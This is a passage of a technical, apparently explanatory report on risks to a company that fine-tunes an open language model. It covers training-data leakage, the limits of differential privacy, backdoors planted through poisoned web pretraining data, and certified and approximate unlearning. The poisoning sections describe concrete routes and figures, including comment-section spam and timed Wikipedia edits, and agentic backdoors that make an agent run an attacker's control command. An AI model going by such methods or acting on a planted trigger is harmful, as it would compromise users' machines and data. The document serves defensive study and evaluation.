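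Two papers from 2026 extend the idea of writing examples into weights, but only to federated learning, in which several organizations train a shared model and send their updates to a central server. *From Efficiency to Leakage* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives each training example its own unit in an adapter, a small component added to the model. The attack works on generative models and with AdamW, a common optimizer that mixes each gradient with earlier ones. The server recovered 53% to 80% of one participant's 800 examples, depending on the model and data, though AdamW often garbled the wording. The rest of the model can use LoRA, but the layer that stores the examples cannot, because a low-rank correction loses too much detail.

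In *MineGrad*, Sami, Sen and Güler (2026) recovered data from LoRA updates using a tampered pretrained model. Their server sees each participant's gradients and can reset the LoRA weights in every round. An attacker can do neither when a company fine-tunes alone and releases only the finished model. So it seems nobody has yet demonstrated the traps of Feng and Tramèr for LoRA in our company's situation, although the other two attacks already work there.

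### What remains of the DP guarantee

DP-SGD's guarantee still holds if the provider is dishonest, because it applies to any fixed starting weights. It holds even if the provider already has a customer's message and designs the weights to reveal whether the company trained on it, as long as the company would start from the same weights either way.

A dishonest provider undermines a common reason for accepting a large ε. The proof allows for an attacker who sees every noisy update, and for a message whose gradient falls entirely on weights that no other message affects. Neither is realistic in ordinary training. Researchers who audit only the finished model usually measure much less leakage than the theorem permits. *Adversarial Sample-Based Approach for Tighter Privacy Auditing in Final Model-Only Scenarios* (2024) describes closing this gap as an unsolved problem. Because of the gap, many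 developers choose an ε of 8 or more and assume that the real protection is far better.

Earlier results already suggested that this assumption depends on the model. *The Last Iterate Advantage* (2024) proposes a formula for the lower leakage when only the final model is released, which held in realistic tests but failed in deliberately constructed examples. *It's Our Loss* (2024) proves that, for a specially constructed measure of error, releasing only the final model gives no extra protection. In *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024), auditors measured much more leakage after choosing starting weights that made the gradients of normal examples very small.

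An attacker can choose starting weights for the same purpose. Feng and Tramèr set a unit to respond only to the target record, so that almost all of the record's clipped gradient falls on a few weights that no other record affects. Suppose training takes T steps and the record enters j of the batches. Ignoring the learning rate, the total change in those weights is then

- j · C plus noise, if the record is in the data
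- noise alone, if it is not

where C is the clipping limit and the noise has a standard deviation of σC√T. The attacker can estimate this change by querying the model before and after fine-tuning.

From these formulas they calculated the leakage for a small image classifier with most of its layers frozen, and found it close to the provable limit at ε = 1, 3, 5 and 8. They did this numerically and did not run the attack thousands of times. The calculation also assumes that the trap stays stable during training, which is easiest to ensure if the attacker also chooses the starting weights of the last layer. These conditions favour the attacker, but the results still show that anyone who doesn't trust the provider can't count on a gap between the limit and the real leakage.

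The limit then matters a great deal. If we ignore δ, seeing the model can multiply the attacker's odds that a customer's message is in the data by at most e^ε, which is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 8,100 at ε = 9.

| Attacker's initial belief | Highest belief afterwards, ε = 1 | Highest belief afterwards, ε = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 73% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.27% | 89% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00027% | 0.8% |

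Someone who thinks it very unlikely that a woman is a client will still think so after seeing the model if ε = 1, but could become fairly sure that she is one if ε = 9.

These limits apply to the most revealing outcomes, and most outcomes reveal less. In Feng and Tramèr's experiments, σ was 1 and each record had a 1% chance of entering a batch. With these settings, about 150 passes through the data give an ε of roughly 8. A record in the training data shifts the total by 150C on average, while the noise has a standard deviation of 122C. The attack's AUC would be about 0.81, much lower than the 0.9997 that ε = 8 allows in theory. The extreme odds arise only in rare runs where the noise happens to favour the attacker. An ε of 8 therefore usually leaks less than the limits in the table, but an AUC of 0.81 is still a serious leak for a debt adviser's clients.

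### Defences

The most reliable defence is to choose ε as if the model will leak as much as the theoretical limit allows, which means a value near 1 if the company doesn't trust the provider, but this reduces accuracy. Zhang and colleagues tested DP-SGD against their own attack on a model fine-tuned to solve mathematics problems. It nearly stopped the extraction at every ε from 4 to 100, but the model's accuracy fell from 14.0% to between 1.2% and 4.6%. Since ε = 100 guarantees almost nothing, the success there shows how far actual leakage can fall below the theoretical limit when the attacker hasn't planned for DP. But models that had learned so little are a poor test. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) did plan for DP in *PreCurious*, and prepared language models that leaked more under DP fine-tuning than honestly pretrained ones did.

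Training fewer weights also helps, but not enough to rely on. LoRA reduced the success of Wen and colleagues' attack from 87.4% to 32.6%, still far above the 4.9% for full fine-tuning from honest weights. Feng and Tramèr's near-tight attack on DP-SGD works even when the victim trains only the last layer. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) also disputes that LoRA protects against membership inference, since an attacker can compare the fine-tuned model with the original. If the company uses an adapter, it should create the adapter itself, because Shi and colleagues' attack depends on one that the attacker supplied. It should also train only on its staff's answers where possible, although these may repeat a customer's details.

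Inspecting the weights is less promising. Shi and colleagues suggest looking for repeated rows or unusual biases, but they expect that attackers could hide these by making the attack somewhat less effective. Zhang and colleagues found that prompting a model to repeat its training queries can expose their backdoor, but not if the secret instruction is a string of nonsense. More general tools often need a reference model for comparison. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) can often read part of a trigger from a suspicious model's weights, but it requires a base model that the auditor already trusts. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) skips its weight comparison when no reference copy is available. Our company suspects the base model itself, so it has no reference to use.

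Wen and colleagues recommend that developers publish checksums for their weights. A checksum is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file, so the company can compare checksums to confirm that it has the developer's original weights. The company should also refuse to run any custom program that comes with the weights, since *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes how such code can steal passwords and other secrets during fine-tuning. But checksums give no protection if the original developer is dishonest, or if an honest developer trained on web text in which someone else had planted a backdoor.

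## When pretraining data are poisoned

Even an honest provider can supply a model that has a backdoor, because strangers wrote most of the text the model learned from. An attacker can create the backdoor by planting text on web pages, without access to the weights, the training code or our company's messages. For this to work, enough of the planted text has to reach the training data, and its effect has to survive later training on clean data.

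### How outsiders can change a web corpus

Research on poisoning long assumed that an attacker could alter the training data, and studied the consequences. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) investigated how an attacker could do this and found two cheap ways.

Many image datasets, like CommonPool, contain only captions and links to the images. When a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy the name and put different images at the old addresses. At 2022 prices, $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.02% of the images in each of ten datasets, and 0.79% in the most exposed one. An attack can succeed with far fewer images. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 of the about 400 million images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on the result. In 60% of cases, the model gave a particular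 picture the wrong label they had chosen for it. They also checked two datasets for signs that someone had already bought domains for this purpose and found none.

Their other method exploits developers' practice of training on snapshots of Wikipedia, which the site makes on the 1st and 20th of each month. The software copies articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so an attacker can predict to within about half an hour when it will reach a given article. Moderators usually reverse malicious edits quickly, but an edit made just before the article is copied stays in the snapshot. The researchers estimated from past edits that an attacker could get malicious text into 6.5% of English articles. Many smaller Wikipedias were more exposed, one at 25.3%. Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive users, so a real attacker would probably poison far fewer articles.

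Wikipedia is also a tiny part of a modern corpus. It supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open collection of pretraining text, while ordinary web pages from Common Crawl supply nearly all the rest. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines comment sections as a way to poison ordinary pages. Spammers already have software that posts comments automatically on thousands of sites.

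### From a comment to the training data

Before a model can learn from a comment on a web page, a crawler has to copy the page, a program has to extract the text without discarding the comment, and the page has to pass the developer's filters. Graf and colleagues estimated how many comments would be lost at each stage without posting anything on other people's sites. They searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 archive for comment sections. In the saved copies, they replaced real comments with their own questions and answers of about 38 words. They then ran the pages through the tools that produced Dolma 3.

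| Stage | Share that passes | Share of all pages remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes simple rules on length, repetition and so on | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of the pages that reach them, so the chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is

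0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%

To place 250 documents in the corpus, an attacker would have to try about 250 / 0.00134 ≈ 186,000 pages, which automated software could easily do.

An attacker would not choose pages at random, though. One who skips pages without comment sections has to post only about 6,300 comments. But only about 23% of the pages with comments let people post without an account. If we count only those, the chance per random page falls to 0.03% and the number of pages rises to about 820,000. The attacker may need even more, because many sites have spam filters and moderators that don't show up in the saved copy of a page. The estimate also comes from a single set of data filters, and other developers use different ones.

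The filters were not designed to catch poison, and they score whole pages. Pages with planted comments passed 5.5% of the time, and pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time. The researchers do not consider this difference significant. An attacker can also gain little by polishing the wording, probably for the same reason. When a language model rewrote the comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had survived, the survival rate did not improve significantly.

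Buying advertisements failed as another way to poison pretraining data, even though anyone can pay to have one appear on thousands of sites. Common Crawl saves a page before the advertisements load, and Graf and colleagues found no text advertisement among more than a million advertising slots. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most of the advertisements appeared in separate frames that text extraction cannot read, and the little text outside those frames came from the advertising software rather than from advertisers.

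### How much poison a model needs

The figure of 250 documents comes from experiments in 2025, which overturned the earlier practice of measuring the threat as a percentage of the training data. In the first direct test of poisoned pretraining, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poison. A fixed percentage would suggest that large models are safer, because attackers would have to plant more poison in a larger corpus. To make up 0.1% of a corpus as large as Gemma 2 27B's, for example, they would need 13 billion tokens.

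In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the percentage of poisoned training data matters. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random. They repeated each combination three times, for 72 models in all.

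The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger and behave normally otherwise. To measure it, the researchers compared the perplexity of the model's text (roughly, how unpredictable the words are) with and without the trigger. An increase of 50 means the text has noticeably broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, and with 100 the attack failed. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens, about a twentieth of their share for the smallest model trained on the usual amount of text for its size. The extra clean text in the largest model's training data had almost no effect on the attack.

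One explanation is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution. It may also matter that clean text never contains the trigger, and so contains nothing to contradict the poison. Other kinds of poisoning do depend on the percentage of poisoned data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that the damage to a model's predictions of ordinary text grows as a power of the poisoned share. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, planted a favourable opinion through fine-tuning data, and 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. The finding that a constant number of poisoned examples is enough is therefore best established for narrow backdoors with a rare trigger.

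An attacker may need more than 250 comments to compromise our company's model. The documents in the experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, while the comments that Graf and colleagues tested had perhaps 50. If the number of poisoned tokens matters more than the number of documents, the attacker would need about 8,400 comments and, by the earlier estimate, would have to try about 6 million pages. Gibberish is also more likely than a fluent question and answer to fail a quality filter. The largest corpus in the experiment was 50 times smaller than Gemma 2 27B's, so we would be extrapolating if we assumed that the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant for the models that companies use.

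Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it without any post-training. An assistant that produces gibberish whenever a message contains a certain phrase would annoy customers, but it wouldn't send them to a fraudulent payment site. The researchers did not test whether this backdoor survives post-training, but they did test whether more clean pretraining removes a different one, which switched a model's output from English to German. That backdoor's success rate fell slowly over at least 1,700 further training steps, and how quickly it fell depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier data.

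### Whether a backdoor survives post-training

We might hope that post-training removes a backdoor, since developers choose that data much more carefully, but the evidence in 2024 was mixed. Zhang and colleagues planted four behaviours and then trained the models on clean conversations, first by imitation and then on pairs of better and worse answers. Three of the behaviours remained measurable: producing gibberish, repeating the prompt, and preferring one product or false claim over its alternative. The gibberish persisted even when only 0.001% of the tokens were poison. The fourth backdoor was meant to make the models comply with harmful requests, but it did not make them measurably less safe. Those models often responded to the trigger with incoherent text, so they had learned something from the poison but perhaps were not capable enough to behave as intended.

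Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a much more dangerous behaviour. Their models become agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a user's computer, and the backdoor makes the agent run a command that gives the attacker control. The team trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them poisoned. Post-training used only clean data and had three steps: imitation of good examples, training on preferred answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

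They compared two kinds of trigger. One is ordinary text that naturally occurs on the computers the attacker wants to reach, so a user's own request can set it off. The other is a rare string that the attacker has to place somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The table shows the share of test prompts on which the finished agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 tries, and the average success rate of a single try. The ranges cover three training runs that differed only in random seed.

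| Model | Ordinary text, 32 tries | Ordinary text, one try | Rare string, 32 tries | Rare string, one try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% | 2.1% (0.0–3.6%) | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) | 1.8% |

The 92.7% fairly measures the danger to a large organization, where an agent meets the trigger many times and one success may be enough. For a single request, the risk is 50.9%. The rare string's successes must be concentrated on a few prompts. If each try had the same 1.8% chance on every prompt, 32 tries would have succeeded at least once on 44% of prompts, but they did so on only 10.5%.

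A company that tried out a poisoned model before adopting it would almost certainly notice nothing wrong. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the malicious command in at most 0.06% of samples.

The attack needed about 500,000 poisoned documents. At the rates estimated for comments, an attacker would have to try about 370 million pages to place that many. The researchers also tested smaller amounts with the rare string on the largest model. In 32 tries, the model produced the command on 1.4% of prompts with 2,500 poisoned documents and on 0.8% with 50,000. These were single training runs, so the difference is probably noise. The results show that a small number of poisoned documents can leave traces of a backdoor, but not that 250 would be enough to take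 over an agent.

#### Why two experiments disagree about larger models

In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, larger models were more vulnerable. Graf and colleagues found the opposite after instruction tuning, a form of post-training in which a model learns to follow requests by imitating good answers. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring one company over a rival. They then measured how often each model rated a sentence favouring that company as more likely than the same sentence with the names swapped. When 0.1% of the tokens were poison, the preference rose by 18.6 percentage points in the smallest model and 19.0 in the largest. After instruction tuning on clean data, 7.4 points remained in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest. The test had 20 questions for each of three pairs of companies, so the 2.6 points may be little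 more than noise.

The most important difference is probably the trigger. A preference between two companies affects ordinary answers, which instruction tuning changes. A backdoor affects only inputs that contain the trigger, which clean post-training data rarely or never include, so nothing in that data directly corrects it. In the experiments with agents, clean post-training even made the backdoor more effective. Before post-training, the backdoor in the largest model worked on an average of 30.2% of prompts with the ordinary trigger, with the three runs ranging from 1.3% to 85.0%. After the first step of post-training, the average was 92.0%. The model had already learned the association before post-training but could not yet act as an agent.

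The poison also differed. Graf and colleagues repeated 40 handwritten passages for each pair of companies, while Hu and colleagues used hundreds of thousands of varied documents. Variety seems to help but is not enough. Another varied set of poisoned documents, which imitated conversations with an agent instead of describing the behaviour in prose, reached only 3.2% on the largest model. Finally, measuring whether an attack succeeds at least once in 32 tries can reveal a rare behaviour that an average preference would hide.

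These differences do not explain everything. Zhang and colleagues also planted preferences between products, and theirs survived post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. It is therefore too early to say whether larger models generally keep more or less of what an attacker plants. The trend among the agents is worrying, but it covers only three sizes, all much smaller than the leading models.

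### What differential privacy limits

Differential privacy (DP) limits how much a few records can change the model, which limits both the leakage of secrets and the effect of poisoned data. But this protection applies only to the data that DP covers.

Suppose an attacker wants our company's assistant to recommend a fraudulent payment site, and sends the company k poisoned complaints in the hope that it will train on them. Let S be the set of finished models with this backdoor, and let p be the probability of S if the company trains on none of the k complaints. If we ignore δ, applying the DP inequality once for each complaint, as for the repeated phone number, gives

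Pr[M(D_pub, D_priv + k poisoned complaints) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) · p

If p is one in a million and ε = 1, five poisoned complaints can raise the chance of a backdoor to at most about 1 in 6,700. The limit grows quickly with k and becomes useless when kε reaches ln(1/p), which is 13.8 here.

| ε for each record | Poisoned records at which the limit disappears |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 139 |
| 1 | 14 |
| 2 | 7 |
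| 8 | 2 |

The guarantee is therefore useful against a handful of poisoned complaints but not against hundreds. It is stronger if the company counts all of a customer's messages as one record, because the attacker then needs k customer accounts instead of k messages. The actual protection may also extend well beyond the limit. When Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 with DP at ε = 13, it learned none of their invented facts, even those that appeared 900 times during training.

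The theorem for fine-tuning does not cover changes to the web text, so there is no such limit for poison there. The probability of S may be one in a million without the poison and close to 1 with it, whatever ε the company uses for its messages. The noise in DP-SGD is not guaranteed to disrupt a backdoor already in the weights. None of the pretraining experiments described here included fine-tuning the poisoned models with DP, so we do not know how often the noise would do so.

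Using DP in pretraining as well puts only a weak limit on the effect of poisoned data. VaultGemma has ε ≤ 2 for each training sequence, so in the same example the guarantee disappears at seven poisoned sequences. The 250 documents in the gibberish experiment would fill about 410 sequences of VaultGemma's length. DP pretraining might still prevent such a backdoor in practice, but its theorem doesn't guarantee that.

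The privacy guarantee for the customers' messages still holds if the web text is heavily poisoned, but it covers only what the model learns from those messages in training. One of the backdoors that Zhang and colleagues planted makes a model repeat its prompt. If the company's software adds a customer's account details to the prompt so that the assistant can answer her question, someone who can insert the trigger may be able to read those details, however small ε is for the training data.

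### Defences

#### Checking where data came from

Checksums can protect datasets that consist of links. The creator publishes a checksum for each image, and the downloading software discards any image that doesn't match. Carlini and colleagues examined ten datasets and reported the problem, after which six of the ten adopted this defense. It stops attackers from swapping images, but it also discards every image that a website has harmlessly resized or recompressed. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online five years later, and only 1.1 million of those matched the original exactly. Checksums that ignore small changes would keep more images but would also let an attacker make subtle changes.

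Wikipedia could make its snapshots harder to poison by copying articles in random order. If the copying took 24 hours and moderators needed 2.5 hours on average to reverse a malicious edit, about 90% of articles would be safe from an edit made at a random moment. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and include corrections from trusted moderators. The researchers estimate that this would catch 90% of malicious edits, compared with 50% for a five-minute hold. These figures are calculated from past edits, and a patient attacker could choose articles that few people watch.

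Neither method works for most web pages. Common Crawl has no trusted earlier copy to compare with, and no moderator who would notice a malicious change. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to find text that outsiders added. They did not test these ideas. Removing comments looks easy and would block the route they studied, but an attacker can also write on forums or set up new websites.

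#### Filtering and rewriting

Content filters have to catch nearly all of the poison. One that removes 99% of 500,000 poisoned documents leaves 5,000, twice the number that still left a trace in the largest agent. The most effective documents in that experiment were ordinary prose, with no strange formatting for a filter to detect. Filters for hazardous topics would probably miss them too, because a false statement about how to set up software doesn't look hazardous. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2026) showed that pretraining data can teach a model a behaviour that never appears in the data, so a developer who searches for examples of that behaviour will find nothing.

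Some developers now use a language model to rewrite web text in better English before training, which can remove poison by accident. Graf and colleagues tested this on about 300 poisoned documents for each of the four behaviours that Zhang and colleagues had planted in 2024.

| Planted behaviour | Documents in which the poison survived rewriting |
|---|---|
| Producing gibberish after a trigger | 1.2% |
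| Repeating the prompt after a trigger | 1.0% |
| Complying with harmful requests after a trigger | 6.7% |
| Preferring one product to another | 65.3% |

Rewriting therefore works well against strange strings but poorly against false claims in fluent English. This is reassuring about the gibberish backdoor, although even 1% of a large enough supply could exceed 250 documents. Rewriting may not stop the attack on agents that uses an ordinary trigger, since a good paraphrase keeps the meaning of a sentence and may well keep the names in it. Poison in fine-tuning data can be even harder to remove. The opinions that Draganov and colleagues planted survived 11 defences applied to the data, including one that paraphrased every example.

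#### Finding the backdoor afterwards

If poisoned data get through, someone has to find the backdoor in the finished model. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that use the model's weights and a small set of clean examples to detect poisoned models, recognize poisoned inputs or restore normal behaviour. Our company has the weights and could collect clean examples, so it could try these methods. But the evidence for such tests is not encouraging. Draganov and colleagues questioned their poisoned models directly and used an automated auditor that questions a model over many turns. These audits sometimes revealed the planted opinion, but did worse when it appeared only after a trigger.

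The provider has options that the company lacks. Zhang and colleagues propose that developers deliberately plant harmless backdoors in their own pretraining data, at several doses, and check which ones still work at the end of training. This would show how much poison it takes to leave a lasting backdoor in a full-size model, and would give researchers realistic cases for testing their detectors. A provider who identifies the poisoned pages can also retrain without them, or try to make the model unlearn them.

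Hu and colleagues think it more practical to control what the model can do. An agent's commands can run in an isolated environment with few permissions, and risky ones can wait for a person's approval. They did not measure how well this works, but it does not require anyone to know the trigger. Our company could have ordinary software check every link in the assistant's answers against a short list of approved payment sites. That would stop the fraudulent link however the backdoor got into the model, though it would not stop the assistant from quietly favouring one manufacturer's products.

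## Unlearning and the data assumed never to need removal

If a customer asks our company to delete her messages, the company can go back to the weights it downloaded and fine-tune them again without her messages. This is practical once a year but not every day. Among the methods that take less compute, those with the strongest guarantees cover only data used in the last part of training, and assume that nobody will ever ask to remove data used in the first part.

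### Certified removal

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, defined what such a guarantee should say. Let A be a training procedure with some randomness, D the training data, x the record to remove, and R the removal procedure. R provides ε-certified removal if, for every D, every x in it and every set S of possible models,

e^(−ε) ≤ Pr[R(A(D), D, x) ∈ S] / Pr[A(D without x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε

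The numerator describes a model that learned from x and then had x removed, while the denominator describes a model that never saw x. Retraining without x achieves ε = 0 because the two models are then the same.

The inequality resembles differential privacy (DP), and a model trained with DP satisfies it without any removal step, since no single record affected the model much. But a removal method can satisfy the inequality even when the model isn't private. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, stores all its examples and gives each new input the label of the most similar one. It has no privacy, but deleting a stored example removes its influence completely.

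Even if a removal procedure brings a model's weights close to those that retraining would produce, they can still reveal that the removed data was used. Suppose one weight responds only to a product name that appeared in a single customer's message. Retraining without that message would leave the weight at exactly zero. If the removal procedure leaves it at 0.001, anyone who inspects the weights can tell that the message was in the training data.

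For linear models, Guo and colleagues solve this in two steps. Training a linear model means finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped error surface. Removing a record changes the bowl slightly and moves its lowest point. Newton's method uses the slope and curvature at the old lowest point to estimate the new one:

w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ

Here w* is the old weights, Δ is the removed record's share of the gradient at w*, and H is the curvature of the error on the remaining records. For example, suppose the model is the average of 2, 4 and 9, which is 5, and the error is half the sum of squared distances. Removing the 9 gives Δ = 5 − 9 = −4 and H = 2, so the new value is 5 − 4/2 = 3, exactly the average of 2 and 4.

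The step is exact for squared error. For logistic regression, a standard linear method for sorting things into categories, it leaves a small error that could reveal the removed record. The second step hides this error by adding a random term to the training objective from the start. Each removal uses part of an allowance set by the amount of randomness, and the developer has to retrain when it runs out.

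#### The frozen part of the network

The proof doesn't apply to deep networks because their loss is not convex. Guo and colleagues therefore take a network already trained on public data, freeze everything except the last layer, and train a linear model on its output. In such cases, they write, "we only need to worry about data removal from the linear model".

This works well for the last layer. In recognizing scenes in photographs, a model that could handle more than 10,000 removals at ε = 1 before it needed retraining got 83.3% right, compared with 88.6% for a model that supported no removals. Each removal took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds to retrain the last layer.

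The frozen part of the network was trained on a billion Instagram images. The paper opens with the example of people asking an online platform to remove their photographs, but people whose images were among that billion cannot use the method it proposes. Like the DP-SGD guarantee, the theorem does not cover the data used to train the starting network.

Guo and colleagues also prove what happens if the frozen part was trained with DP. If its training satisfies (ε₁, δ₁)-DP and removal from the last layer is (ε₂, δ₂)-certified, the whole procedure provides certified removal with

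ε = ε₁ + ε₂ and δ = δ₁ + δ₂

The developer leaves the frozen part of the model unchanged when a deletion request arrives. Replacing it with one that never saw the record could change a probability by a factor of up to e^ε₁, and the last layer could contribute another factor of up to e^ε₂. These factors multiply, so the ε values add. For a customer with one sequence in VaultGemma's pretraining data (ε₁ ≤ 2) and one message in the training data of a last layer with ε₂ = 1, the total is at most 3, which allows a factor of about 20. With an ordinary pretrained model, ε₁ has no known limit, so the total has none either.

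This combination can also be more accurate than using DP throughout. On photographs of house numbers, with a total ε of about 0.1 and support for ten removals, a network trained entirely with DP got 22.7% right. A DP network with a last layer designed for data removal got 71.2%, because that layer needed much less noise.

### Core weights and user weights

Training only the last layer limits what a model can learn from private data. Golatkar, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Mixed-Privacy Forgetting in Deep Networks*, found a way to adapt the whole network and still keep a bowl-shaped error surface. They divide the training data into core data, which they assume nobody will ask to remove, and user data, which people may withdraw. Their examples of core data are ImageNet and large, freely available collections for a particular task. The model's output for an input x is

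f(x) = f_core(x) + ∇f_core(x) · w_user

The first term is an ordinary deep network trained on the core data. The second estimates how that network's output would change if its weights shifted by a small amount, w_user. Training on the user data changes only w_user. Since w_user enters the formula linearly and the training objective is squared error, the best way to remove a record is again a Newton step. The network has too many weights to compute the step exactly, so the method approximates it and adds noise to hide the difference.

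In their experiments on image classification, they removed 10% of the user data in ten requests. Each request took two or three passes through the remaining data, compared with 50 for retraining. The model was about as accurate as one fine-tuned in the usual way. A developer can also delete all the user data at once by setting w_user to zero, which leaves only the core network.

#### A photograph in both parts

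The method assumes that the core data and the data to be removed do not overlap. Suppose a woman posted a photograph of herself on her blog, and it ended up in the core data. She later uploaded the same photograph to an app, whose developer used it as user data. The model scores each name it might attach to a picture. The table gives made-up scores for her name when someone shows the model her photograph.

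| Model | Core network | User weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before her request | 6.0 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| After removing her photograph from the user data | 6.0 | 0.1 | 6.1 |
| After setting all user weights to zero | 6.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 |
| Never trained on her photograph | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

As promised, the removal procedure gives the same result as retraining the user weights without her photograph. But she wanted the result in the last row, which no setting of the procedure produces. An audit that compares the model with retrained user weights would find nothing wrong. It might even show that her photograph was unusually easy to remove, because the core network already recognized it and left the user weights little to learn.

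In one experiment, Golatkar and colleagues added 30% of a set of aircraft photographs to the core data and also kept the full set as user data, on the assumption that nobody would ask to remove that 30%. The model became more accurate, and less information about the deleted images remained in the user weights. This is harmless for aircraft photographs, but it means a developer improves both measures by declaring more data core. Our company could do the same by deciding that customers' messages from before 2024 will never need removal.

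### Facts from fine-tuning and facts from pretraining

Language model developers mostly use unlearning methods that lack such a guarantee. The simplest is gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse on the text to be forgotten so that the model is less likely to produce it. A gentler variant, negative preference optimization (NPO), treats the text as an example of a bad answer. Many methods train on other text at the same time to preserve the model's remaining knowledge.

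The best-known tests of these methods avoid pretraining data. *PreUnlearn* (2026) sorts benchmarks into two groups. In TOFU and MUSE, researchers first fine-tune a model on new material and then try to remove part of it. TOFU, for example, uses questions about 200 invented authors. In WMDP and RWKU, the model already has the knowledge to be removed. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) kept to fine-tuned models because most developers don't disclose their pretraining data and pretraining a model on a large controlled corpus costs too much.

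*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows formally that a developer can remove fine-tuned knowledge without harming the rest by restoring the model from before fine-tuning. It also shows that, under certain assumptions about how knowledge overlaps in the weights, removing pretrained knowledge always harms some other knowledge. A method that does well on TOFU may therefore only be moving the weights a short distance back to where they were before fine-tuning.

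#### Invented people and celebrities

In *PULSE*, Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues (2025) compared the two cases on LLaVA-1.5, a 13-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images and text. They trained it on facts about 100 invented people, then had it unlearn 50 of them. Separately, they picked 45 celebrities it had already learned well and had it unlearn 20. For unlearning, they used gradient ascent, gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original model, and negative preference optimization (NPO).

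All three methods reduced the model's accuracy on the people it was supposed to forget, wherever the knowledge came from. On MMBench, a general test of skills such as recognizing objects and reading charts, unlearning the invented people lowered the model's score by at most about 10%, but unlearning the celebrities lowered it by more than 90%, which left the model practically useless.

Repeated deletion requests caused similar damage even for fine-tuned facts. When the researchers split the 50 invented people into five groups and removed one group at a time, the model had lost almost all its general ability by the end. A company that receives a deletion request every week would reach that point within about a month.

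The comparison is imperfect because the researchers used LoRA, which restricts how the weights can change, to unlearn the invented people but do not mention using it for the celebrities. Part of the collapse may therefore come from changing more of the network.

The choice of methods also matters. Chew and colleagues tested nine methods on 139 real people, landmarks and other things that two models knew from pretraining. They tuned each method separately and evaluated it on new images and questions. Gradient ascent and NPO came last on both models. The table shows accuracy in percent on one type of question for the newer model, Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters. SCRUB trains the model to differ from the original model on the targets and match it elsewhere, and RMU disrupts the model's internal representation of the targets.

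| Method | Targets, shown in an image | Targets, named in text | Other concepts, shown in an image | Other concepts, named in text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8 | 86.3 | 86.7 | 85.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 67.8 | 66.0 | 64.8 | 67.9 |
| NPO | 68.6 | 66.2 | 65.4 | 68.4 |
| SCRUB | 3.1 | 41.2 | 84.1 | 87.0 |
| RMU | 2.5 | 83.9 | 84.3 | 85.3 |

Gradient ascent and NPO damaged all knowledge about equally. SCRUB and RMU were far more selective, so the results in *PULSE* overstate how destructive it is to unlearn pretrained facts. But after RMU, the model could still answer questions about a landmark when they named it, though not when they showed it in a photograph, so RMU had blocked only one way of reaching a fact that was still in the model. SCRUB also left a good deal of the targeted knowledge in place.

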